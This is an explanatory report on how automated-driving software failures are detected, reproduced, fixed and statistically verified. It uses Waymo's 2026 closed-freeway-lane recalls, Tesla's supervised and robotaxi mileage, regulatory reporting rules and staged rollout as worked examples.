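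Completely new objects are harder still. For *DriveOSS* (2026), a dataset of unusual objects on roads, a network limited to a fixed list of classes produced the first labels, so people had to find and mark the unfamiliar objects by hand. An offline model with the same limitation could fail to label an overturned lorry even with ten seconds of footage of the approach.

Later frames help reveal when a detector has missed an object because it was distant or briefly hidden. A different sensor also helps. Labels from lidar are a better test of a camera-based detector than labels from another network using the same camera. But most customer cars don't have lidar, so a company may have to make this comparison on test cars and assume that the results apply to customer cars.

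Engineers can also have people check a random sample of the automatic labels. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest comparing the tested network with stronger ones on unlabelled data, then using a moderately sized labelled subset to check how well their disagreements match real errors. In the example with a million pedestrians, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about six whom both models missed, enough for a rough correction. But if both models missed only one pedestrian in a million, the sample would almost certainly not include that person.

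## From a recorded failure to a fix, and whether the fix worked

Once a label confirms that the perception component missed a lorry, engineers have to repair the software without breaking anything else. They reproduce the failure, look for its cause and search the fleet's recordings for similar cases. Then they either change the software or stop the vehicle from driving in those conditions. They run old tests on the new version, release it to part of the fleet and monitor how it performs. The failure can still recur after all of these steps. In 2026 Waymo's robotaxis kept driving into closed freeway lanes after three rounds of repairs. The company's recall reports make this case unusually easy to follow.

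### Reproducing a failure and finding its cause

Engineers first feed the recorded sensor data to the software version that was driving. If it misses the lorry again, they can change one part at a time until the software detects it. If the original version detects the lorry in the replay, the car's computer may have been overloaded during the drive and dropped a frame, or the upload may have left out a sensor's data.

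For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. One, a system tester at a large Chinese carmaker, described critical failures that are intermittent and hard to reproduce under identical conditions. Tracking one down often involves the test team, the system's owners and outside suppliers. None of the nine practitioners offered a general solution.

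Intermittent failures also make a repair harder to confirm. If a failure appears in one replay out of 50, the unrepaired software has a 98% chance of passing a single replay. Engineers need to run about 150 replays to bring its chance of passing all of them down to 5%.

Sometimes the data never reach the engineers. A product engineer in China told Song and colleagues that complete logs are hard to get, especially from vehicles in other regions. Rules on moving data across borders may require a company to first build a local data centre and remove sensitive details.

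Other failures appear only on the car's computer. A senior engineer at a technology company in the UK reported that a network can behave differently after engineers convert and shrink it for the vehicle. A server running the original network might detect a lorry that the car missed. Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which feeds recorded or simulated data to the real vehicle computer, can expose the difference. The researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through their contacts, so the study shows that these problems exist but not how common they are.

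Some failures have a small, specific cause. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a diagnostic function could flag a harmless rounding error as a mismatch in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code in the three affected vehicles. Engineers can check such a fix by running the function on the same numbers again. A failure in a neural network, such as the one involving the cyclist in front of the brick wall, is harder to trace to a specific cause.

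The search for similar cases should also collect scenes that the software handled well. If engineers retrain a network only on clips of closed lanes that it failed to recognise, it may learn that any traffic cone means a closure and start braking for cones beside an open lane. Clips of harmless cones help prevent this and also show how often vehicles encounter cones.

### Choosing a repair and checking for side effects

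Retraining and testing take time, while an operator can sometimes narrow the ODD within hours. But a restriction only works if somebody can recognise the forbidden condition before the car is in it. An operator can mark next week's planned road works on the map, but not lanes that a crew closed ten minutes ago after a crash.

Before releasing a software change, engineers rerun old tests, called regression tests, to check that everything that used to work still does. Song and colleagues recommend that these tests include failures and newly encountered situations from the road. The set of tests then grows with every repair, though their interviewees had no reliable way to tell when it was comprehensive enough.

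A 30% drop in failures on a regression test can be weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 100,000 randomly sampled recorded encounters and the new version fails 14, having corrected 12 of the old failures and introduced six new ones. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 18 changed results would be as likely to go one way as the other, and at least 12 would be corrections about 12% of the time. The large sample doesn't make this evidence stronger, because the other 99,982 encounters had the same result with both versions. Engineers also need to look at the six new failures one by one, since a single missed pedestrian could matter more than a dozen corrected errors about parked cars.

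Release usually happens in stages. The engineer in the UK described staggered releases with mileage targets, and a system analyst in Sweden said it was hard to determine how much road data is enough. Two interviewees mentioned limits on time and equipment, which can force a team to accept known limitations.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and correct it. This process is called a recall even when no car goes back to a workshop. Waymo owns its robotaxis and updates their software itself.

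Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on April 19, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on April 20. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo put in place "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures.

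On May 18, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and the company's Safety Board decided on a recall on June 8.

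Waymo described no deployed fix in the first version of its report, dated June 17. According to the July version, Waymo started updating the software on June 16, began to resume freeway service on June 25, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. Freeway driving had been restricted for a little over five weeks. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

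Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, citing the documents for the second freeway recall, 26E086. On November 6, Waymo released another update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

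| Entries in 2026 | Number | Latest repair before them |
|---|---|---|
| April 11, Phoenix | 1 | None |
| April 19, Phoenix | 5 | None |
| May 18, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Measures following the April entries |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | June software update |
| November 9, near Burlingame, California | 3 | November 6 software update |

According to Rivers, the day after the Burlingame entries a robotaxi tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The DMV called the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety". *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the DMV noted the entries had continued despite the restriction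 and corrective steps that followed the May incidents.

The order became public on November 17, and Waymo said it had also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It had been offering them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It filed recall 26E086 on November 19. At the end of November it was still developing a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the interim. Waymo said the closed-lane events behind this recall had caused no collisions or injuries.

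### Reconciling the counts

The table adds up to 24 entries, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. News reports of the ban often mention only the three cars near Burlingame and the one at the roadblock, because the DMV cited those incidents as grounds for its order. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, says the three Burlingame cars entered construction zones "on separate occasions". But the DMV described a single closure on Route 101, and the recall notice dates all three entries to November 9.

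When several cars enter the same closure, the entries are closer to one failure than to several. The cars run the same software and meet the same cones, so if one misreads the layout, the next probably will too. All 13 spring entries happened on three days. In principle, this dependence also gives a fleet operator an advantage over a human driver. If the operator notices the first entry quickly enough, it can route all the other cars around the closure.

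The two recalls differ in size because they cover different vehicles. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, all capable of driverless freeway operation. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles with either the fifth- or the sixth-generation system. The Machine Record cites a report that also gives 3,871 for November, but somebody probably copied that figure from the June recall.

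The fleet has also grown quickly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered only 1,212 vehicles, which had run software older than a November 2024 release. If the chance of a failure per mile stays the same, a fleet nearly four times as large will have nearly four times as many failures. Incident counts from different periods are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many miles the fleet drove in each.

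### Why the closures came back

The April and May entries happened in different ways. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs at ramps into planned closures, a problem an operator can partly address with a better map. In the Bay Area, they drove through gaps between cones. The May diagnosis was also imprecise. If engineers don't know whether the car failed to recognise a construction zone or recognised it and gave it too little weight, they can address both possibilities, but they will have trouble telling which fix worked.

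Waymo's reports don't explain why the problem returned in October. More than three months passed between the return to freeways and the first entry in the autumn count. The June update may have worked on the closures the cars met over the summer and failed on others, or a later software release may have undone part of it. The problem may also have returned earlier, if the count only started in October.

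In June, Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had tried quick fixes for three problems, on freeways, on flooded roads and around school buses, and had further incidents each time. He argued that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on April 11 and used a rapid stand-down process without waiting for more incidents. He also thinks temporary restrictions are hard to get right, because the operator has to keep track of changing real-world hazards. The autumn entries strengthen his criticism of the freeway fixes.

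Koopman also points out that each recall came only after prominent news stories, though he concedes that this is a correlation. The date of a recall doesn't reliably show when the cars were repaired. In the school-bus case, Waymo finished updating its cars two weeks before it decided on a recall.

### Flooded roads and school buses

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The failure was in how the software responded to the water it had detected, so a better water detector might not have helped.

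Waymo narrowed the ODD on the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May. A restriction like this can prevent harm immediately, but it depends on predicting where water will collect. It also doesn't change how the software responds to a flooded lane.

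The school-bus failure began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, in which Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo had already designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and this had caused no trouble around stopped school buses. After the release, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Tests of only the blocking-avoidance feature or only the new prediction method could easily have missed this.

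According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company decided on a software fix on October 30 and installed it between November 5 and 17. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record, the agency said most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, when the fix was supposed to be complete.

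That shows that the fix did not end the problem, but not whether it helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and nearly 51 weeks then passed before the query. If the weekly rate of incidents had stayed the same, about 85% of them would have happened in the second period simply because it was longer. "Most" could mean that 51% happened in that period, in which case the weekly rate fell more than fivefold, or that 95% did, in which case it more than tripled. School holidays and fleet size would shift these figures further.

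Waymo filed another recall on the same day as 26E086, this one for intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it, in which a robotaxi was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update on November 6, before it filed the recall.

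### Who noticed

The record is clearest for the school buses. On September 22, 2025, Waymo's field monitoring picked up an event in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went ahead too early. Nobody issued a citation for it, and the first citation that Waymo linked to the fault came three days later. In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while studying a rise in such events, and the company later identified the September 22 event as the first. Its monitoring had therefore recorded the failure before any outsider reported it, but the company took weeks, and more incidents, to recognise the pattern. After the fix, police and schools remained an important check on whether it had worked, because Waymo had already declared every car repaired.

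Waymo's report on the freeway closures describes the committee's meetings but not how the committee learned of the events. At least one of the May entries became public through a widely shared video that appeared to show police chasing the car. In November, another driver filmed the robotaxi at the rolling roadblock. Waymo's report on the flooded road doesn't identify who noticed that event.

### How many clean miles a fix needs

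Suppose a failure happens once per million miles, and engineers release a fix. By the rule of three, 3 million miles without that failure are enough to reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that the failure rate is unchanged.

They are not enough to show that the fix is good, because the failure rate could still be almost as high as before. To show that it has fallen at least tenfold, engineers need an upper limit of one failure per 10 million miles, which takes 30 million clean miles. The table gives the chance of passing each test for fixes of different quality.

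| True effect of the fix | Chance of 3 million clean miles | Chance of 30 million clean miles |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | Practically zero |
| Failures halved | 22% | Practically zero |
| Failures cut tenfold | 74% | 5% |
| Failures cut a hundredfold | 97% | 74% |

A fix that really cuts failures tenfold will probably fail the 30-million-mile test, because about three failures are still likely over that distance. Engineers who want a good chance of proving a tenfold reduction need either a much better fix or many more miles. If one failure occurs in the shorter test, engineers can extend the test to 4.7 million miles rather than reject the fix.

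These figures assume that engineers know the old failure rate exactly, but they usually have only a few failures to estimate it from. If x failures occurred in the M₁ miles before the fix and none in the M₂ miles after it, the chance of a result like this from a useless fix is

(M₁ / (M₁ + M₂))^x.

If a failure occurred 20 times in 20 million miles before a fix, engineers need about 3.2 million miles without another to reduce the probability of seeing such a run with an ineffective fix to 5%. They need 4.1 million miles after five failures in 5 million, and 19 million after a single failure in the first million. A company that acts after the first failure, as Koopman recommends, will therefore wait the longest for statistical evidence that its fix worked. It is better to test the fix in other ways as well than to let more failures accumulate before acting.

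Clustered incidents can make a fix look worse than it is. In the 37 days up to November 6, Waymo's cars had eight recorded closed-lane incidents, or about 0.65 every three days. Three more cars entered closed lanes within three days of the November 6 update. If the entries were independent and the update had changed nothing, the chance of three or more would be only 2.8%, which would suggest that the update had made things worse. But all three cars entered the same closure, in Burlingame. Counted as one incident, their entries are what one might expect if the update did little, since the chance of at least one incident in three days at the old rate is 48%. They are also compatible with a modest improvement.

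### Miles that include the situation

Miles driven without a failure are evidence about how a car handles closed lanes only if it encountered some. Suppose a car encounters a coned-off freeway lane once per 10,000 miles and wrongly enters 1 in 100 of them, which makes one failure per million miles. Three million typical miles would then include about 300 closures, and software without the fix would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of handling them all correctly.

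If road crews mostly work at night and the test cars mostly drive by day, the same 3 million miles might contain only 30 closures. Unchanged software would then have a 74% chance of recording no failures. The chance is the same if ten cars pass each of 30 closures and the layout of the cones determines what all ten do.

Engineers should therefore count distinct closures and report the miles as background. Counting closures also keeps them from mistaking a lack of driving for a fix. A fleet that has stopped driving on freeways will have no freeway incidents, however bad its software is, so the weeks without incidents since Waymo's suspension are no evidence that its cars can handle closed lanes.

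A company can look for closures instead of waiting for them. It can send cars past officially announced road works, build closures on a test track, or replay every closure in its archive through the new software. But a map can already include announced closures, and a test track has only the layouts that someone thought to build. A replay can show whether the software recognises the cones, but not whether the car would still steer between them.

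*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. The ban allows this because it applies only to driverless operation and testing. But if engineers count only actual entries, the software will look fixed when a careful specialist is preventing them.

### What companies must monitor and report

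ISO 21448 requires a manufacturer to set up a monitoring process before release, and to assess and deal with new hazards it finds while the vehicles are in use. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

US recall law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect within five working days of determining that one exists. On June 8, Waymo's Safety Board decided on the first freeway recall, and NHTSA dates the company's report June 12. Because the deadline runs from the company's decision, the report was on time even though two months had passed since the first entry in Phoenix. A manufacturer must also describe its remedy. When Waymo reported the flooding defect with only an interim measure, NHTSA told it to file an amended report.

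Companies operating automated vehicles must also report crashes to NHTSA under a standing order from 2021. A June 2025 amendment gave them five days to report serious ones. They reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. But the order doesn't cover a car that drives along a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 autumn entries, so a regulator relying on crash reports alone would not have learned of any of them.

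California rewrote its rules on April 28, 2026. Companies no longer have to count disengagements, which occur when the automated system switches off or a test driver takes over for safety. They now report crashes, total miles, system failures that make a test driver take over, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts as hard if the car loses at least 3 m/s of speed while decelerating at more than 5 m/s², a threshold much like a trigger on a customer's car.

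Like a hard-braking trigger, these categories miss a robotaxi that confidently follows a closed lane at a steady speed. A police officer who sees it can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer judged the driving dangerous.

Before April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. The new rules also let it restrict which roads a company's cars use, the weather and hours they drive in, or how many cars there are. The November freeway ban is one such restriction. To have it lifted, Waymo has to submit data on how it corrected the problem. Paoletto reports that the company must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. A mileage total alone would be weak evidence that they can.

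Elsewhere, monitoring and reporting duties depend more on the approval a vehicle needs before sale. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after sale and report critical ones to the authority that approved the system. In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 sets monitoring and reporting duties for fully automated vehicles.

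Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a regulator that monitors vehicles in use, but the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Perren, Balcombe and colleagues (2022) had already designed such monitoring, initially for driverless shuttles travelling at up to 20 mph. They proposed that companies immediately report injury collisions and any event that invalidates the safety argument behind the vehicle's approval. The second requirement could cover a car in a closed lane even if it hit nothing. They also wanted evidence from other sources, because the vehicle's own event recordings miss some events.

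## Moving from driver assistance to automated driving in stages

New software typically runs first without controlling the car, then drives while a person supervises, then drives alone in a narrow ODD, and finally in a wider one. This order lets failures appear while few people are at risk, or while somebody can still prevent a crash. Waymo moved in the opposite direction in November 2026, when it took its robotaxis off freeways and kept them on city streets, where they had a longer record.

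### What each stage should show

Each stage produces data that the earlier ones can't, so each needs its own evidence. A cautious company might set its gates like this.

| Stage | New data | Evidence for moving on | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent running** | Missed objects and disagreements with the driver | A low miss rate in randomly chosen clips | A new version fails on cases that the old one handled |
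| **Supervised driver assistance** | Takeovers, and other drivers' reactions to the software | Few errors that would have caused a crash without the driver | Drivers stop noticing errors |
| **Automated driving, narrow ODD** | Failures with nobody at the wheel to prevent them | A low failure rate in every permitted condition, and a known cause for each serious failure | A serious failure that could recur before engineers fix it |
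| **Automated driving, wider ODD** | Failures in the new places, speeds or weather | A low failure rate in the new conditions alone | A serious failure in a new condition, which the company can then withdraw |

Software that runs silently never controls the car, so engineers can't learn from it whether its braking would have surprised the driver behind. They can learn this from supervised driving, but the supervisor also prevents many of the crashes they want to count. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, 2023) points out that driverless operation removes this confounding effect.

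A company should need less evidence to return to an earlier stage than to advance to the next one. Suppose its target is at most one serious failure per million miles, and its cars have three in the first million. A system that exactly meets the target would have three or more failures 8% of the time, so the count alone doesn't prove that the system falls short. The company should still restrict the system, because someone may die while it waits for proof, and an unnecessary restriction only means fewer rides. Deciding in advance how many failures will trigger a restriction also makes it harder to explain away each one afterwards.

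### Customers or trained drivers

Tesla sells its system to customers at the supervised stage and learns from the cars they pay for. These cars cover whole countries, including roads and weather that a test team would never choose. Other companies, including Mobileye and Mercedes-Benz, also learn from customers' cars.

Waymo pays trained drivers instead. In a new city, it first maps the streets and tests with specialists at the wheel, and later removes the driver. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the mapping and supervised testing for the company's first German city. Waymo decides where its cars take risks, and its driverless miles are direct evidence of how the software performs. The method was slow at first. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous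 miles and one more year to drive the next 10 million. It did not reach a million driverless miles until 2023.

Waymo now expands much faster. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

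Despite its billions of customer miles, Tesla has introduced its robotaxi service in stages, much like Waymo. The service began in a small part of Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the front seat. Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* reports that Tesla then moved the monitors to a chase car and later removed them, keeping only occasional remote control. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida where unsupervised service was growing. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's cars still carried a safety driver.

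The rollout has been slower than Tesla promised. According to The Standard, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in mid-2025 that the service would be available to half the US population by the end of that year. Expansion has since picked up. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026) reports that the Austin service area grew from 443 to 689 square miles in less than a month, although users found that they could not get rides in some parts of it.

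The larger step would be to let customers' own cars drive unsupervised. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy expects this around the second quarter of 2027, with version 15 of the FSD software. Tesla will then depend on owners to keep cameras clean and tyres in good condition, whereas a robotaxi operator can check both at a depot.

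### Miles with and without a supervisor

Tesla's customers had driven 10.1 billion supervised miles by May 2026, nearly 3.8 billion of them on city streets, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026). They were adding 28.8 million miles a day, and at that rate the total would pass 16 billion by early December. Robotaxis had driven far fewer miles.

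| Driving | As of | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| **Tesla customers' cars, supervised** | May 2026 | 10.1 billion |
| **Tesla robotaxis, unsupervised** | July 22, 2026 | 380,000 |
| **Tesla robotaxis, unsupervised** | Early September 2026 | 1 million |
| **Tesla robotaxis, unsupervised** | End of September 2026 | About 2 million |
| **Tesla robotaxis, possibly including supervised miles** | December 2, 2026 | 10 million |
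| **Waymo robotaxis** | August 2026 | More than 200 million |

Kothari notes that Tesla did not say how many of the 10 million miles were unsupervised. Most probably were. By July, paying passengers had travelled only about 2.1 million supervised miles in Tesla's robotaxis, and the fleet's daily distance has since risen to about 230,400 miles, nearly three times the figure six weeks earlier. By comparison, Tesla's customers drive 10 million miles in about eight hours.

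Waymo adds about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026), or roughly 550,000 a day. In California, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September. Nearly half of its miles were driven without a passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026), which brings in no revenue but tests the software just as well.

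*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, another paper from Waymo, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives the US death rate for 2024 as 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 200 million miles would produce between two and three deaths, so Waymo's record is still short for comparing its death rate with that of human drivers, though it is long enough to compare injury rates.

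The same paper notes that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from the official data. At the end of 2025, Waymo was the only company the researchers knew of that had published both crashes and detailed mileage. Tesla occasionally publishes totals, but they don't show when or where its cars drove.

### What 380,000 clean miles can show

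In July 2026, Elluswamy told investors that Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". He said that in any reported incidents, others had hit a stationary Tesla (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

If we accept the claim, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of

3 / 380,000 ≈ 1 / 127,000.

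At best, then, the record rules out rates above about one notable incident per 127,000 miles. A system that averaged one every 200,000 miles would still have a 15% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. US drivers average one death per 83 million miles, so a system could be about 650 times as deadly and still have a 5% chance of driving that distance without a death.

Tesla also decides what counts as "notable." Electrek reports that government documents listed at least 17 incidents by May. These don't necessarily contradict Elluswamy, because until then a human had supervised most of the robotaxis' miles, and some of the incidents may have been minor. A company can also make itself look safer than it is by choosing when to announce a clean total. Scanlon and colleagues recommend that companies justify the period they report on.

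Electrek reports that Tesla's Austin robotaxis had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026, about four times the average human rate in similar conditions. This comparison may overstate the difference, because companies have to report crashes with any property damage, while people often don't report small crashes. Scanlon and colleagues cite one estimate that police never hear of about 60% of damage-only crashes, and another of 84%. If the human rate included only crashes known to the police, correcting for the 60% estimate would reduce the ratio for damage-only crashes from about 4 to 1.6, and correcting for the 84% estimate would make the robotaxis' rate lower than the human rate.

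### Why supervised miles mislead

Suppose software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and drivers catch 99.9% of these errors. The cars then crash once every 10 million miles. In general, if the software makes e dangerous errors per mile and drivers catch a share c of them,

crashes per mile = e(1 − c).

The crash record reveals only this product. These three hypothetical systems have the same record under supervision.

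| Dangerous error every | Driver catches | Crash every, with the driver | Crash every, without the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 99.9% | 10 million miles | 10,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 99% | 10 million miles | 100,000 miles |
| 1 million miles | 90% | 10 million miles | 1 million miles |

The last column is a worst case. Without the driver, the distance between crashes would fall towards these figures but might not reach them, because other road users sometimes get out of the way and the software sometimes corrects itself.

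Tesla's own numbers show how much depends on c. The company reports one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Electrek notes that Tesla counts crashes differently from the national data, but suppose both figures are right. On the simple model, the software alone would match the average driver only if supervisors catch no more than 88% of the errors that would otherwise cause a major collision:

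1 − 660,000 / 5,300,000 ≈ 0.88.

If they catch 99%, the software alone would have a major collision every 53,000 miles. The collision figures are consistent with either.

Driving more supervised miles gives a more precise estimate of the product but doesn't separate e from c, so a mileage total is a poor criterion for moving to the next stage. Musk first indicated that 6 billion miles would be enough for Tesla, then said it needed 10 billion. The fleet passed 10 billion in May, but Tesla's customers still had to watch the road in December.

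Supervised miles remain useful for testing perception, because the recordings show misses even when the driver prevents a crash.

### Counting the errors that drivers catch

Takeovers are the most direct evidence about e. Engineers can replay each takeover in simulation and estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose drivers take over 1,000 times in a million miles, and the simulations show that 20 of these would have ended in a crash. The software then makes at least one crash-causing error per 50,000 miles. The true rate is higher if drivers missed some errors.

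Engineers can look for those errors by searching recordings without using the driver's reactions. Suppose an offline model finds 50 dangerous errors, and drivers had taken over in 45 of them. The estimate of c is then about 90%. This estimate is too high if the model and the drivers miss the same subtle errors. The same problem arises when engineers use one sensor to check another.

Raw takeover rates are much harder to interpret. Hetzner (2025) compared 724 highway miles per intervention for Tesla's newest software at the time with 17,311 miles for Waymo, based on 2023 figures. The gap is large enough to suggest a real difference, but Tesla's customers take over for their own reasons, such as a missed exit, while Waymo's test drivers follow company instructions. A company can also raise its miles per intervention by telling drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the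 testing more dangerous.

### Fading attention

Better software gives drivers less practice at catching errors. Tesla had 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of June 2026. Dividing the fleet's 28.8 million daily miles among them gives an average of about 19 miles a day with the system per subscriber. At one dangerous error per 10,000 miles, the average subscriber would encounter one about every 17 months. At one per 100,000 miles, the interval would be 14 years, longer than many people keep a car.

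People are bad at watching a system that rarely needs them to act. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Waymo stopped developing driver-assistance features partly because of this problem. In 2017 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said that employees testing an early motorway assistant had napped, put on make-up and used their phones.

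If drivers pay less attention as the software improves, they can cancel out the improvement. Suppose dangerous errors become ten times rarer, falling from one per 10,000 miles to one per 100,000, but drivers catch 99% of them instead of 99.9%. The cars then crash as often as before, once every 10 million miles. If the catch rate falls to 95%, they crash every 2 million miles. The company may see only that takeovers have become rarer, because an error that a driver overlooks produces no takeover.

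Trained safety drivers can also stop paying attention. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. But an employer can limit shifts, put a second person in the car and dismiss someone who stops watching. A carmaker has weaker ways to keep its customers attentive, mainly cabin cameras, steering-wheel sensors and warnings. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million US cars to strengthen such checks on drivers using Autopilot, after NHTSA concluded that the existing ones might not prevent misuse. Even a camera that confirms a driver is watching the road can't show whether they would recognise an overturned lorry in time.

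Some errors leave even an attentive driver too little time to react, as may have happened in the 2.5 seconds before the Pony.ai crash. Engineers therefore can't assume that an attentive driver would have caught the error in time.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A company cannot collect billions of driverless miles before it approves driverless operation, so it has to combine a short driving record with other evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, combines the two using only the parts of a prior belief that engineers can defend and the worst case for the rest.

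Suppose engineers can defend just one statement, that with probability θ the software fails at most ε times per mile. They want to show that it fails less often than a looser limit, p. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly ε. It puts the remaining probability just above p, where the software is unacceptable but has the best chance of surviving a test. After N miles without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is within the limit is at least

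θe^(−εN) / (θe^(−εN) + (1 − θ)e^(−pN)).

Here, p is the US death rate, one per 83 million miles, and ε is a tenth of p. The table gives the distance that must be driven without a death to reach 95% confidence.

| Initial confidence, θ | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The rule of three, which uses no prior belief, gives a required driving distance of about 250 million miles. Strong evidence from simulation, track tests and design reviews can shorten that distance considerably, while an engineer who starts out doubtful needs a longer one.

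If a death does occur, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. The engineers' statement does not rule out perfect software, so the least favourable prior after a death would place all of θ on that possibility, and perfect software could not have caused the death. Engineers can avoid this result only if they can also defend a minimum failure rate.

### Building confidence from a small start

Before a modest expansion, a company can ask the easier question of how likely a failure is during the next stage. In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini examine the common practice of running a system on a small scale and expanding as long as nothing goes wrong. They prove that the practice is sound in the right circumstances and work out how much confidence it justifies.

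A simplified calculation shows the principle. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the software has practically no dangerous faults, and know nothing about its failure rate if they are wrong. Let x be the chance that faulty software would have survived all the driving so far. If the next stage is m times as long as that driving, the chance of completing it without a failure is

(0.9 + 0.1x^(1+m)) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

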